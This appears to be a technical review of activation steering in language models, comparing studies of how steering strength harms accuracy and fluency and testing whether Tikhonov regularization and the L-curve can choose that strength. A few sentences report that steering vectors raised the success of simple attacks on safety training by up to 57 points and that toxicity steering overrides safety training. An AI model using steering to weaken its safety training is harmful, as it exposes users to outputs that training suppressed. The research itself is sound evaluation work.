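| η | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | −5.20 | −3.45 | −2.15 | −0.95 | +0.60 | +0.05 | −0.60 | −1.30 |

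The formula 4.9η − 20η² matches all eight values to within 0.4 points. Theory predicts this shape for an imperfectly trained model, and the formula's maximum is at η = 0.12. The gain of 0.6 points is only 12 questions, so it may be chance. Not every model follows this shape. Steering in either direction hurt the base version of Mistral 7B about equally, and the loss roughly doubled between η = 0.2 and 0.4, whereas a loss proportional to η² would have quadrupled.

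Yu and colleagues conclude that chat models withstand steering better than base models. Their data support this only weakly, because they steered the chat and base versions at different layers in most of the pairs. They chose the layer where steering worked best for each model, which was layer 3 for Qwen 2.5 7B chat and 18 for its base version, and layer 11 for Mistral 7B chat and 31 for its base version. Steering at an earlier layer may do less damage because the model has more layers left in which to recover. Only the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B were steered at the same layer, and the chat version lost more, 2.85 points against 0.65 at η = −0.4.

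The steering vector's direction matters as well as its length. At η = −0.2, adding the mean-difference vector lowered the Llama chat model's score by 0.6 points. A vector of the same relative length, made from ten sparse-autoencoder features and added two layers later, lowered it by 3.4 points.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models with contrastive vectors for three behaviours, at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, with changes in accuracy "typically below 5%". That holds for three Qwen models, whose MMLU scores moved by at most 3.2 points, but Llama 2 7B fell from 59.6% to between 51.1% and 56.0% across all six settings.

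Other entries in their results are weak evidence about steering. Gemma 7B scored 22% with and without it, which is below chance. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 46.1% unsteered and as much as 58.4% steered, but Yu and colleagues measured 70.4% for the same model without steering. The low unsteered score probably reflects trouble with the answer format, which some vectors happened to reduce. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models had exactly the same score at every setting, which is hard to explain unless steering had no effect on those answers.

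*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports the steadiest results. Its vectors change how much circumstances, such as a family tie, affect the moral decisions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each time Sauter and Schirmer add a vector, they rescale the hidden state to its original length, so steering changes only its direction. The unsteered model scored 68.8% on MMLU. It lost between 1.0 and 3.1 points at strengths of −5 and 5, the ends of their range, and scored highest at strengths between 0 and 2.

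The loss in accuracy varied by subject. With the vector for family ties at −5, accuracy fell by 4.1 points in the humanities and by 1.8 in the social sciences. Many of MMLU's humanities questions are about moral scenarios, so part of the humanities loss may be the intended change in moral judgment. The benefit of steering was also moderate, with each unit of strength moving the probability of the rule-breaking choice by about two percentage points.

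### Summaries at increasing strength

Summarization is a harder test because the model has to write text that stays faithful to a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters while the models summarized chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They used mean-difference vectors to control topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability, at strengths from −5 to 5, and generated 250 summaries for most settings. They measured perplexity and repetition, and compared the summaries with human-written ones by shared words and similarity of meaning.

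With sentiment steering on Llama 8B, the summaries' similarity to human-written ones was stable at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. Across all models, quality dropped substantially beyond a strength of 2. With toxicity steering, quality fell sharply beyond 1, but toxic language usually appeared only beyond 2, so steering alone had no useful range. The models' safety training had suppressed toxic language, and steering strong enough to overcome that training also severely degraded the text.

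As steering strength increased, the model's output first included made-up facts that fit the vector, more often with sentiment vectors than with readability vectors. At higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

Prompts had almost no effect on quality, but on the 1-billion-parameter Llama they were weaker than steering for some properties. An encouraging prompt raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. On larger models, prompts and steering were about equally effective. Combining them reduced the strength needed. On Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone at 1.5. Anyone who struggles to find a good strength could therefore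 start by improving the prompt.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies differ in several respects at once.

| Study | Strongest setting | Task | Largest reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.4 times the hidden state's length, on one token | MMLU | 5.2 points |
| Li and colleagues | 1.5 times the mean difference | MMLU | 8.5 points |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 5 times their vector, with the length restored | MMLU | 3.1 points |
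| Braun and colleagues | 5 times the mean difference | writing summaries | loops of repeated words |

A rough conversion to relative strength makes these results easier to compare. In the Qwen3 models that Wu, Zhao and Chen steered, the vector was 12% to 27% as long as the hidden state. If the same held for the other mean-difference vectors, strengths of 1.5, 2 and 5 would correspond to relative strengths of 0.18–0.41, 0.24–0.54 and 0.60–1.35. Li and colleagues would then have stopped near the point where summaries start to deteriorate, and Braun and colleagues would have gone far past it. The Eiffel Tower experiment is consistent with these estimates. Its best relative strength was 0.57, and the model broke down above about 0.67.

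A steering strength that does little damage can also have little effect. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, steering had no visible effect below a relative strength of about 0.33, and the range that Yu and colleagues call safe ends at 0.2. They still detected an effect in that range because they read the model's answers to a moral questionnaire from its probabilities, which show shifts too small to change the text. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they report a slope of 1.42, so a relative strength of 0.2 moves an answer by about 0.28 on a five-point scale. An obvious change in the writing will usually require stronger steering.

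Multiple-choice scores can also stay high when steering has damaged the model's output. Yu and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Suppose steering gives the word "Eiffel" a probability of 99%, the correct letter 0.6% and the other three letters 0.4% combined. The answer still counts as correct, although the model would almost never have given it.

Errors can accumulate as a model generates text. If each token had a 1% chance of sending an answer off course, a one-token answer would stay on course 99% of the time, but a 128-token answer, the longest allowed for graded answers in SteerScope, would do so only 28% of the time.

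The number of steered tokens matters too. Yu and colleagues steer only the last token of the prompt, so later layers can still use unaltered hidden states for the rest of the question. Sauter and Schirmer found that steering every token changed the model's judgments much more than steering only the last one. Li and colleagues say in one place that they steer the prompt tokens and in another that they steer the tokens after the prompt, which makes their losses harder to interpret.

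### Which measure gives the earliest warning?

Relevance often falls before fluency. In English, relevance fell more than fluency with all 13 methods that Yang and colleagues compared on the 2B model. But part of this loss is the intended effect, since bringing an unrelated concept into an answer makes it less relevant. The simplest prompt in SteerScope is an instruction to include the concept even if it makes no sense. On the 9B model, this prompt lowered relevance by 0.51 points and raised fluency slightly. A limit on lost relevance would therefore rule out some strengths merely because they bring in the concept as intended.

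Fluency doesn't have this problem, and sometimes it falls first. At the best strength for the Eiffel Tower, the fluency grade was well below the instruction grade. Several weak methods in SteerScope also lose more fluency than relevance. A vector taken from the main direction of variation among positive examples raised the 2B model's concept score by 0.24 but lowered fluency by 0.36 and relevance by 0.25. Fluency that falls faster than relevance may therefore indicate a poor vector, which a different strength won't fix.

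The judge's fluency grades may be unreliable. Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench, in which the judge's grades correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as people's grades correlated with each other. But that figure combines the three grades, and Xenos and colleagues found much weaker agreement on fluency alone.

Counting repetitions takes less computation and may be at least as informative. Braun and colleagues use Distinct-2, which is the number of different word pairs as a share of all word pairs. "The tower the tower the tower" contains five pairs but only two different ones, so it scores 0.4. Of their measures of the text itself, Distinct-2 responded most strongly to moderate steering. Louapre also found that repeated three-word sequences closely track the judge's fluency grades. Counting repetitions still requires generating text, but it can replace most of the fluency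 grading.

Perplexity is less reliable when computed on the steered model's own output. Repeated text becomes easy to predict after a few rounds, so perplexity can fall while the text gets worse. Neither measure detects an invented fact in a fluent sentence. In the summaries, invented facts appeared before the loops, and Braun and colleagues found them by reading. For tasks that depend on a source, someone has to compare at least a sample of the output with that source.

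Accuracy on MMLU is easy to measure but a poor warning of damage. It can rise under weak steering, and it can stay nearly level while other behaviour changes. The vectors that Li and colleagues tested changed the success rate of simple attacks on the models' safety training by as much as 57 percentage points, but lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 8.5. Similarly, SteerScope found that the ranking of methods by how often they made the model refuse harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings. A model that will face harmful requests therefore needs a separate safety test at the chosen strength.

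Cross-entropy on ordinary text is still the measure of damage that takes the least compute. But SteerScope includes neither cross-entropy nor KL divergence, so even this broad comparison doesn't show how much fluency or accuracy a model loses when either rises by a given number of nats. A user could estimate this for a particular model and vector by measuring cross-entropy, repetition and a few task scores at each of several strengths. They would need to check the estimate for each new vector, because vectors of equal relative length can do very different amounts of damage.

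## Can steering be written as a Tikhonov problem?

An inverse problem is the task of working out a cause from a measurement of its effect. In computed tomography, a scanner measures how much X-rays weaken as they pass through the body, and a computer reconstructs the density of the tissue at every point. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) gives other examples, such as sharpening a blurred photograph or calculating the initial temperatures along a metal rod from those at a later time. These problems are hard because a small measurement error can greatly change the answer. In the rod, for example, heat spreads out, so very different starting temperatures can lead to nearly the same later ones.

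Tikhonov regularization stabilises such problems by penalising large solutions, and a simple version of steering leads to the same formula.

### Noise and small singular values

A linear inverse problem has the form

Ax + e = b

where x is the list of unknown numbers, the matrix A describes how the measurement works, e is noise and b is the data. Chung, Español and Nguyen (2014), in *Optimal Regularization Parameters for General-Form Tikhonov Regularization*, start from this equation. Whoever solves it knows A and b, but neither x nor e.

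The singular value decomposition splits A into independent channels. In each channel the measurement multiplies one component of x by a number s, the singular value, and adds some noise. Dividing the data by s recovers the component, but it divides the noise too:

b/s = x + e/s

Suppose two channels have singular values of 1 and 0.01. The true component is 1 in both, and the noise is 0.01 in the strong channel and 0.03 in the weak one. The data are then 1.01 and 0.04. Dividing each by its singular value gives estimates of 1.01 and 4, so noise of 0.03 in the weak channel causes an error of 3.

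Tikhonov regularization minimises ‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x‖² instead. In a single channel this is (sx − b)² + λx², and setting its derivative to zero gives

x = sb/(s² + λ) = [s²/(s² + λ)] × b/s

The fraction in brackets is the filter factor. It is close to 1 where s² is much larger than λ and close to 0 where s² is much smaller, so the penalty mostly removes the channels that magnify noise. (Chung and colleagues write the penalty weight as λ², which puts λ² into the fraction.) In the example, λ has the following effect:

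| λ | Filter factors | Estimates (truth: 1 and 1) | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.01 and 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 1.01 and 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 and 0.09 | 1.01 and 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 and 0.001 | 0.92 and 0.004 | 1.00 |

Clason's lecture notes, *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020), split the total error into the noise that gets through and the part of the true solution that the filter removes. A small λ lets through too much noise, and a large λ removes too much of the solution.

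The best λ in this example is about 0.0003, which brings the weak channel's estimate to 1, but only someone who already knew x could identify it. If the noise in that channel had been −0.03, division would have given −2, and every increase in λ would have improved the estimate. The best λ depends on the noise, so a rule for choosing it requires either a known noise level or a way to infer it from the data.

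### Steering in the same form

Let δ be the change that steering makes to the hidden state. A readout w assigns a weight to each entry of the hidden state, and the weighted sum w·h measures how strongly the behaviour is present. Adding δ changes this sum by w·δ. If b is the change the user wants, the steering problem is to minimise

(w·δ − b)² + λ‖δ‖²

This is Tikhonov's problem with a matrix A that has only one row, w. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives

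(w·δ − b)w + λδ = 0

For any positive λ, δ must therefore be a multiple of w. Writing it as αw turns the equation into α‖w‖² − b + λα = 0, so

δ = αw, with α = b/(‖w‖² + λ)

Suppose ‖w‖² = 4 and b = 2. With λ = 0, the strength is 0.5 and the readout changes by 0.5 × 4 = 2, the full amount. With λ = 4, the strength is 0.25 and the readout changes by 1, half the amount. The filter factor ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + λ) is the share of the wanted change that steering achieves.

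Choosing the strength α is therefore equivalent to choosing the penalty weight λ. Solving for λ gives λ = b/α − ‖w‖², so a strength of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty weight of 16. As λ grows from zero, the strength falls from b/‖w‖² towards zero. A strength above b/‖w‖² would need a negative λ, because it overshoots the target.

Different pairs of b and λ can give the same strength. A strength of 0.25 also results from b = 1 and λ = 0, so one can't tell from the strength alone whether the user wanted a small change or accepted half of a large one. A rule for λ can help only if the user has a separate reason for choosing b.

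The derivation also assumes that the steering vector points along the readout. A mean difference usually won't do so exactly. For a fixed vector v, the same minimisation gives

α = b(w·v) / ((w·v)² + λ‖v‖²)

If v has length one and lies at 60 degrees to the example's w, then w·v = 1, and the full change requires a push of length 2 along v, compared with length 1 along w.

Some steering methods already use this algebra. Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there, especially when their attention to the image is low. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, use a measure of that attention as the readout. When it falls below a threshold, they add b w/(‖w‖² + 0.000001), where b is the shortfall. With LLaVA-1.5-7B always choosing the most probable token, this lowered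 the share of captions that mention an absent object from 47.8% to 40.0%. The constant only prevents division by zero, so λ is effectively zero and the threshold determines the steering strength. They chose the threshold by its results on a benchmark.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) minimise a weighted sum of two penalties across all layers, one on the distance from a target state and the other on the size of the added vectors (*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*). They tune the weights empirically, and the user sets the target. Writing steering as a quadratic problem gives a formula for the best vectors to add, but some numbers in the formula must still be found by trial.

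### Three forms of the compromise

Tikhonov's form minimises a weighted sum of misfit and size. Ivanov's form minimises the misfit with a limit on the size, and Morozov's form minimises the size with a limit on the misfit. In the example, λ = 4 gives a push of length 0.5 that falls short of the target by 1. Limiting the length to 0.5 gives the same push, and so does limiting the shortfall to 1.

The agreement holds for one prompt at a time. Suppose that another prompt already shows more of the behaviour and needs a change of only 0.5, and that the user keeps the same setting:

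| Form | Setting | α when b = 2 | α when b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | λ = 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Ivanov | length at most 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Morozov | misfit at most 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Tikhonov's form again makes half of the wanted change, Ivanov's makes all of it, and Morozov's does not steer this prompt. Ordinary steering with a constant strength of 0.25 would overshoot, changing the readout by 1. Choosing a form therefore means choosing what should stay constant across prompts.

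Morozov's form is common in steering, usually with no misfit allowed. *DIAL* (2026) computes the smallest change to the hidden state that raises a classifier's score to a target, then adjusts the state's length in a separate step. *RAPTOR* (2026) does something similar with a probe, a classifier trained on hidden states, and targets such as a probability of 0.9999. It reports reaching the target in every run, but this follows from how the method calculates the strength and is little evidence about the text the model then writes. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses a form related to Ivanov's, choosing from a list of strengths the largest one that keeps the KL divergence below a threshold.

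Every solution of Tikhonov's problem also solves a constrained problem for some limit, according to a theorem in *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* (2019). The converse requires more conditions. *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* (2012) states it for convex misfit and size (roughly, both curves are bowl-shaped) and excludes solutions that already minimize the limited quantity. This exception applies to steering when the user requires the full change. Any positive λ gives less than the full change, while λ = 0 accepts every δ with w·δ = b, however long. Only the limit as λ shrinks to zero gives the shortest δ. This isn't a problem in practice, since the formula for α gives that limit directly.

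Nonlinearity is a bigger obstacle. *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions* (2018) notes that the forms are no longer equivalent when a nonlinear measurement makes the problem non-convex. The S-shaped response to steering can make it non-convex. Suppose that a concept appears with probability F = 1/(1 + exp(−4(α − 2))) and the user minimises (1 − F)² + λα². As λ falls below about 0.19, the best strength jumps from almost 0 to about 2.1. No value of λ gives α = 1.9, where the concept appears 40% of the time, but minimising (1 − F)² subject to α ≤ 1.9 does.

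The forms can also differ in stability, as *Lagrange duality for the Morozov principle* (2014) shows for inverse problems. If the readout barely responds to the hidden state, with ‖w‖ = 0.2 instead of 2, then for b = 2 and a permitted misfit of 1, Morozov's form requires a push of length 5, ten times as long as before. Tikhonov's form with λ = 4 shortens its push to 0.1. Methods that must reach a target can therefore make very large changes where the readout is weak, unless they also limit the size of the change.

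### Where the analogy breaks down

Steering has no true δ to recover, whereas a patient in a scanner has an actual tissue density, and a good λ brings the reconstruction close to it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors pointing in clearly different directions produced equivalent behaviour, in tests of five traits on two models. The classical question of whether the solution converges to the truth as the noise disappears has no counterpart in steering.

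The penalty also has a different purpose. In an inverse problem, it discourages large solutions because magnified noise has probably inflated them. In steering, it discourages a large δ because that damages the output, though the length of δ is only a rough guide to how much. Skifstad and colleagues' method is designed to keep interventions small. It raised the share of truthful answers from Qwen 2.5 14B on TruthfulQA from 55% to 81%, but lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 71.7%. In tomography the best λ is a matter of fact, even when it is unknown, but whether the gain in truthfulness justifies the loss in accuracy depends on what the user needs.

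Another difference is that a single readout has only one singular value, ‖w‖. Tikhonov's method is useful in tomography because it keeps the reliable channels and suppresses the rest. With only one channel, λ just rescales the push.

The method matters more when a user steers several behaviours at once. Suppose the user wants to raise a readout for honesty by 1 and leave one for politeness unchanged, in a hidden state with two entries. The readouts are nearly parallel, with (1, 0) for honesty and (1, 0.1) for politeness. The only exact solution is δ = (1, −10), which is very long for such a small change. The singular values are 1.42 and 0.07, and the small one makes the solution long. With λ = 0.01 the solution becomes (0.66, −3.31), which is a third as long and raises honesty by 0.66 and politeness by 0.33. Its direction also changes, so adjusting the strength of the exact solution could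 not have produced it.

Fitting a readout from data is another problem with many singular values. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted one for people's birth years to 8,000 hidden states from Llama 2 7B, each with 4,096 entries. Their theory considers each principal direction of the data, meaning the independent directions along which hidden states vary. The fitted weight on such a direction is

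covariance with the target / (variance + β/n)

where β is the ridge constant and n the number of examples. A direction unrelated to birth year still has a small covariance with it by chance. If β = 0 and hidden states hardly vary along that direction, dividing by the tiny variance makes the weight large. For a target with a standard deviation of 1, an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1. With β = 10,000, the weight falls below 0.0001.

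Emneby and colleagues then tested whether the fitted directions could change the model's answers. They copied the component along each direction from one person's hidden state into another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. The direction fitted without a penalty predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but copying its component left the squared error at 13.7, the same as without intervention. With a penalty of β = 10,000, the error fell to 7.1. So Tikhonov regularization can help steering a great deal when it is used to find the direction. However, Emneby and colleagues chose β by trying a range of values and measuring the effect of the intervention, and even a well-chosen β does not determine the steering strength α.

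Finally, the formula for δ gives the exact change in a linear readout at the steered layer, but the text also depends on the later layers, which are nonlinear. Skifstad and colleagues measured how closely each layer of Gemma 2 2B acts like a fixed linear map by linearising it around 50 different inputs and scoring the similarity of the resulting maps' main directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated inputs, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts on the same topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers, where people usually steer. A linear calculation may therefore be a fair guide to small pushes, but there is less reason to trust it at strengths that visibly change the text.

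### What would count as noise?

The classical rules require either a known noise level or noise that is detectable in the data. Steering has at least three candidates for this noise, but none behaves like e in Ax + e = b.

One is error in the estimated steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors work less reliably when the differences between individual training pairs point in different directions. A researcher can estimate the random part of this error by rebuilding the vector from different subsets of the data. But the error is in A, which the classical equation treats as known, and α can't filter it out because α scales the whole vector. More data may not remove the error either. Xenos and colleagues introduced unbalanced topics into their training examples, and these would distort the vector no matter how many examples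 they used.

Linearization error, the gap between the predicted and actual effect of a push, is another candidate. Skifstad and colleagues bound a layer's deviation from its linear approximation by ½L‖δ‖², where L is a constant for that layer, so doubling the strength can quadruple the error. Unlike measurement noise, whose level is fixed before λ is chosen, this error depends on λ.

The scatter in evaluation scores looks most like ordinary measurement noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation between questions. If their variances are 0.3 and 0.1, the standard error of the average score over 50 questions is √(0.4/50) = 0.09 with one answer to each question and √(0.13/50) = 0.05 with ten. The standard error is easy to estimate, but if it is used as the permitted misfit,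 grading more answers reduces the permitted misfit and makes the steering stronger. That makes sense in tomography, where better data support a more detailed image, but the damage from steering doesn't depend on how many answers anyone has graded.

### Bakushinskii's veto

The L-curve and generalized cross-validation are rules that don't require a noise level, so using them would avoid the problem of defining one. Mathematicians call such rules heuristic because Bakushinskii published a proof in 1985 that, if the original problem is unstable, no rule based only on the data can guarantee convergence to the true solution for every possible noise.

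The proof begins by assuming that such a rule exists. Noise-free data are a possible measurement at every noise level, so the rule must return the exact solution for them. It must also do so for noise-free data from a sequence of other causes, chosen so that their data converge to the original data. But these data are also increasingly accurate measurements of the original cause, so the solutions must converge to that cause. Small changes in the data therefore produce only small changes in the exact solution, which means the problem was already stable.

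People use heuristic rules anyway, partly because they often don't know the noise level. The theorem also covers the worst case, in which the noise looks like something a real cause could have produced, but random errors seldom look like that. For example, the grain on a blurred photograph is rougher than the blurred image itself, and a rule can use that difference. *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) proves that several heuristic rules converge under conditions that exclude such noise. *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022) points out that anyone who can repeat the measurement can estimate the noise level from the repetitions.

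The veto also doesn't rule out heuristic rules for problems with finitely many unknowns. *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reply, that a finite problem in this field normally approximates an infinite one, such as finding the temperature at every point of a rod, and the user needs to know how good the approximation is. This reply is weak for steering because a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers that doesn't approximate anything continuous, and with one readout the exact solution only requires dividing by ‖w‖². The veto therefore doesn't forbid a heuristic rule for steering strength, but it doesn't support one either, because there is no true δ for the rule to approach.

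Heuristic rules for choosing the regularisation strength work when errors look different from the signal. They may fail for steering if a topic is unbalanced between the two sets of examples, because the topic then shifts the mean difference as consistently as the behaviour does.

Ivanov's form also avoids the need for a noise level, but it requires an upper limit on the size of the solution, as *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) notes. Such a limit can be hard to justify in tomography. In steering, it may be easier to supply than a noise level, because we can measure how much damage a push of a given size does to the model.

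As of early December 2026, no paper on the preprint server arXiv appears to have tested the L-curve, generalized cross-validation or the discrepancy principle for choosing steering strength, so it is still unclear how well these classical rules would work.

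## Does the L-curve have a usable corner for steering?

The L-curve is the best-known way to choose a penalty weight λ when the noise level is unknown. The user solves the Tikhonov problem for many values of λ and plots the logarithm of the misfit ‖Ax − b‖ horizontally against the logarithm of the solution's size ‖x‖ vertically. In many inverse problems the points form an L, and the user takes the λ at its corner. A similar plot can be drawn for steering, with the missing part of the behaviour on the horizontal axis and the damage on the vertical one. This plot sometimes bends too, but noise doesn't cause the bend, and its position depends on the axes.

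### The corner in an inverse problem

In *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems*, Per Christian Hansen attributes each arm of the curve to one of the two kinds of error. On the steep arm, λ is too small to suppress the magnified noise from the weak channels. In the earlier example with singular values of 1 and 0.01, fully including the weak channel adds a component of 4 to the solution but reduces the misfit by only 0.04.

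λ is too large on the flat arm, so the penalty removes real signal. Cutting the strong channel's estimate by 10% shortens the solution by about 10% but raises the misfit from 0.04 to 0.11. The corner lies where the dominant error changes from one kind to the other.

Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, proposed defining the corner as the point of greatest curvature. With X the logarithm of the misfit, Y the logarithm of the size and primes for derivatives with respect to λ, the curvature is

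κ = (X′Y″ − X″Y′) / (X′² + Y′²)^(3/2)

The curvature κ is positive where the curve bends like an L and negative where it bends the other way. In the two-channel example, κ peaks at a λ of about 0.0035, roughly ten times the best value. At that λ, the weak channel's estimate is 0.11, but its true value is 1. Hansen also found that the λ at the corner tends to regularize slightly too much.

Often the user has only separate points on the curve and no formula to differentiate. In that case, Hansen and O'Leary smooth the points by fitting a straight line to each group of five neighbours, draw a smooth curve through the result and compute its curvature. To save work, the user can start with a few points on each side of the corner, solve the problem again at the estimated corner, add the new point and repeat. *An adaptive pruning algorithm for the discrete L-curve criterion* (2007) instead examines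 thinned-out versions of the curve at several scales, so that small kinks aren't mistaken for the corner.

The L-curve needs logarithmic axes because on plain axes it bends like an L whatever the data, as Hansen notes. Hansen and O'Leary explain the problem with a related method that keeps the strongest channels and drops the rest. On plain axes, each added channel contributes a segment whose slope depends only on its singular value. The slope is the same whether the channel carries signal or noise, so Hansen and O'Leary see "no hope" of telling the two apart. On logarithmic axes, the slopes for signal and noise differ.

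### Failures, and why people use it anyway

Martin Hanke showed in 1996 that the rule fails when the true solution is very smooth, meaning that a few strong channels contain almost all of it. Hansen illustrates this with a problem of 64 unknowns. The best solution used about four channels, but the corner let in ten, because the noise in the extra channels did not yet lengthen the solution noticeably. The chosen λ was more than a million times too small. (Hansen writes the penalty weight as λ², which makes the factor about 1,250.)

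Curtis Vogel found another failure in the same year. As the number of unknowns grows, the corner may not stay near the best λ. Hansen simulated this with up to 100,000 unknowns, and in Vogel's setting the square root of the chosen λ was never off by more than a factor of 1.5. Hansen adds that the size of a real problem usually stays fixed, because the measuring equipment determines it.

The evidence for the L-curve comes mainly from such tests. Hansen and O'Leary solved two test problems 200 times each, with widely varying noise levels, and the corner rarely gave a bad result. It also worked when the errors in neighbouring measurements were correlated. They concede that one can always construct a problem on which the rule fails.

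Kindermann and Raik (2019), in *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator*, keep only the part of the curvature formula that can become large. They prove that the resulting rule converges if the noise is irregular enough, a condition that Bakushinskii's veto makes unavoidable. One version picks the λ at which a small percentage change in λ changes the solution's size by the smallest percentage.

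### One steering direction gives a straight line

In the linear steering problem, the user wants to change a readout w by b and adds αv. The misfit is b − α(w·v) and the size is α‖v‖. Eliminating α gives

misfit = b − (w·v/‖v‖) × size

When steering uses one fixed direction, the plot of misfit against size is a straight line. In the earlier example, with ‖w‖ = 2, b = 2 and v along w, sizes of 0, 0.5 and 1 leave misfits of 2, 1 and 0. Each equal increase in size reduces the misfit by the same amount, so the line has no corner. An error in w or v changes the line's slope but keeps it straight. In an inverse problem, the corner appears because a weaker penalty adds noisier channels to the solution, and a single fixed direction has no more channels to add.

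Logarithmic axes don't give the curve a usable corner. When v lies along w, the slope of the log-log curve is −λ/‖w‖². In the example it is −4 at λ = 16, −1 at λ = 4 and −0.25 at λ = 1. The curve gets flatter as steering gets stronger, whereas an L would get steeper. This agrees with a theorem by Teresa Regińska, cited by Hansen, that the log-log curve bends the wrong way at both ends, beyond the smallest and the largest singular value. With a single singular value, those two ends cover the whole curve. A program that looks for the greatest curvature will therefore return one end of its search range. Kindermann and Raik's rule doesn't help either, because it always picks the smallest λ, which means making the full change.

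A bend does appear if the user plots squared misfit against squared size on linear axes, as the squares in Tikhonov's formula might suggest. If t is the achieved share of the wanted change and both axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the points are ((1 − t)², t²), and the curve bends most sharply at t = 1/2. Choosing the corner would therefore give half of the wanted change for every model, behaviour and prompt, purely because of the squaring.

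### A bend from the model's response

Real steering curves can also bend because the behaviour follows an S-shape and eventually saturates, while the damage keeps growing for some time. Suppose, for illustration, that the concept appears with probability 1/(1 + exp(4 − α)) and that the damage is 0.02α², which could be a rise in cross-entropy in nats. The shortfall is one minus the probability. The last two columns show how steeply the curve climbs from the row above.

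| α | Shortfall | Cost | Steepness, plain axes | Steepness, log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.08 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.28 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

On linear axes, the curve turns upwards near α = 6, like an L. Beyond that point, more steering raises the penalty a lot and reduces the shortfall only slightly. On log-log axes, the same points bend the opposite way. Going from α = 6 to 8 raises the penalty by 78% but removes 85% of the remaining shortfall, so the extra steering looks worthwhile in relative terms. The log-log slope is −2/(α × probability), which keeps flattening as α increases through all positive values, so the curve has no corner on these axes.

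Plain axes have a defect of their own: the corner moves when the user changes a unit. Above α = 1, the curvature in this example is greatest at about 5.6. Multiplying the cost by a constant gives:

| Cost as plotted | α at the corner | Concept probability there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002α² | 7.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.02α² | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.2α² | 4.7 | 0.67 |

The model is the same in all these rows. Hansen and O'Leary point out that on log-log axes, changing units shifts the curve without changing its shape. This example has a corner only on axes where the choice of units does affect the shape.

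The restriction to α above 1 is also necessary. The curvature on plain axes is greatest at α = 0, where the cost starts out flat and the probability is already rising slightly. Without the restriction, the rule would select α = 0, which means no steering. Hansen and O'Leary had a similar problem with a false second corner in one of their tests, and excluded it by capping the size of the solution.

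### Rescaling both axes

Kneedle, a popular rule for finding a bend in a curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 so that their units don't affect the result. It then picks the point farthest from the straight line between the curve's two ends. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026), for example, uses it to choose the number of topics in a collection of texts.

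The strength Kneedle picks depends on where the sweep ends. In the example, it picks α = 5.4, 6.3 and 7.3 for sweeps that start at 0 and end at 8, 12 and 20, respectively. The choice also depends on how damage is measured. In the sweep that ends at 12, plotting perplexity instead of the rise in cross-entropy moves the choice from 6.3 to 7.0.

Once both axes run from 0 to 1, the distance from the line is proportional to

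(share of the possible gain) − (share of the greatest damage)

Kneedle therefore maximises a score, just as an ordinary sweep maximises the harmonic mean. The score determines how much damage offsets a given rise in the concept's probability. If the sweep ends at α = 8, a rise from 2% to 98% exactly offsets 1.28 nats of damage. If it ends at α = 20, the same rise offsets 8 nats. The user doesn't have to set a limit on damage, but choosing where the sweep ends has much the same effect.

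### Coarse grids and noisy grades

Published sweeps rarely have enough points to locate a corner. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of sparse-autoencoder features, uses nine strengths: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Smoothing over five neighbours, as Hansen and O'Leary do, would span more than half of that grid. In the worked example, Kneedle places the corner at α = 10 with all nine strengths, but at α = 5 if the researcher leaves out 20.

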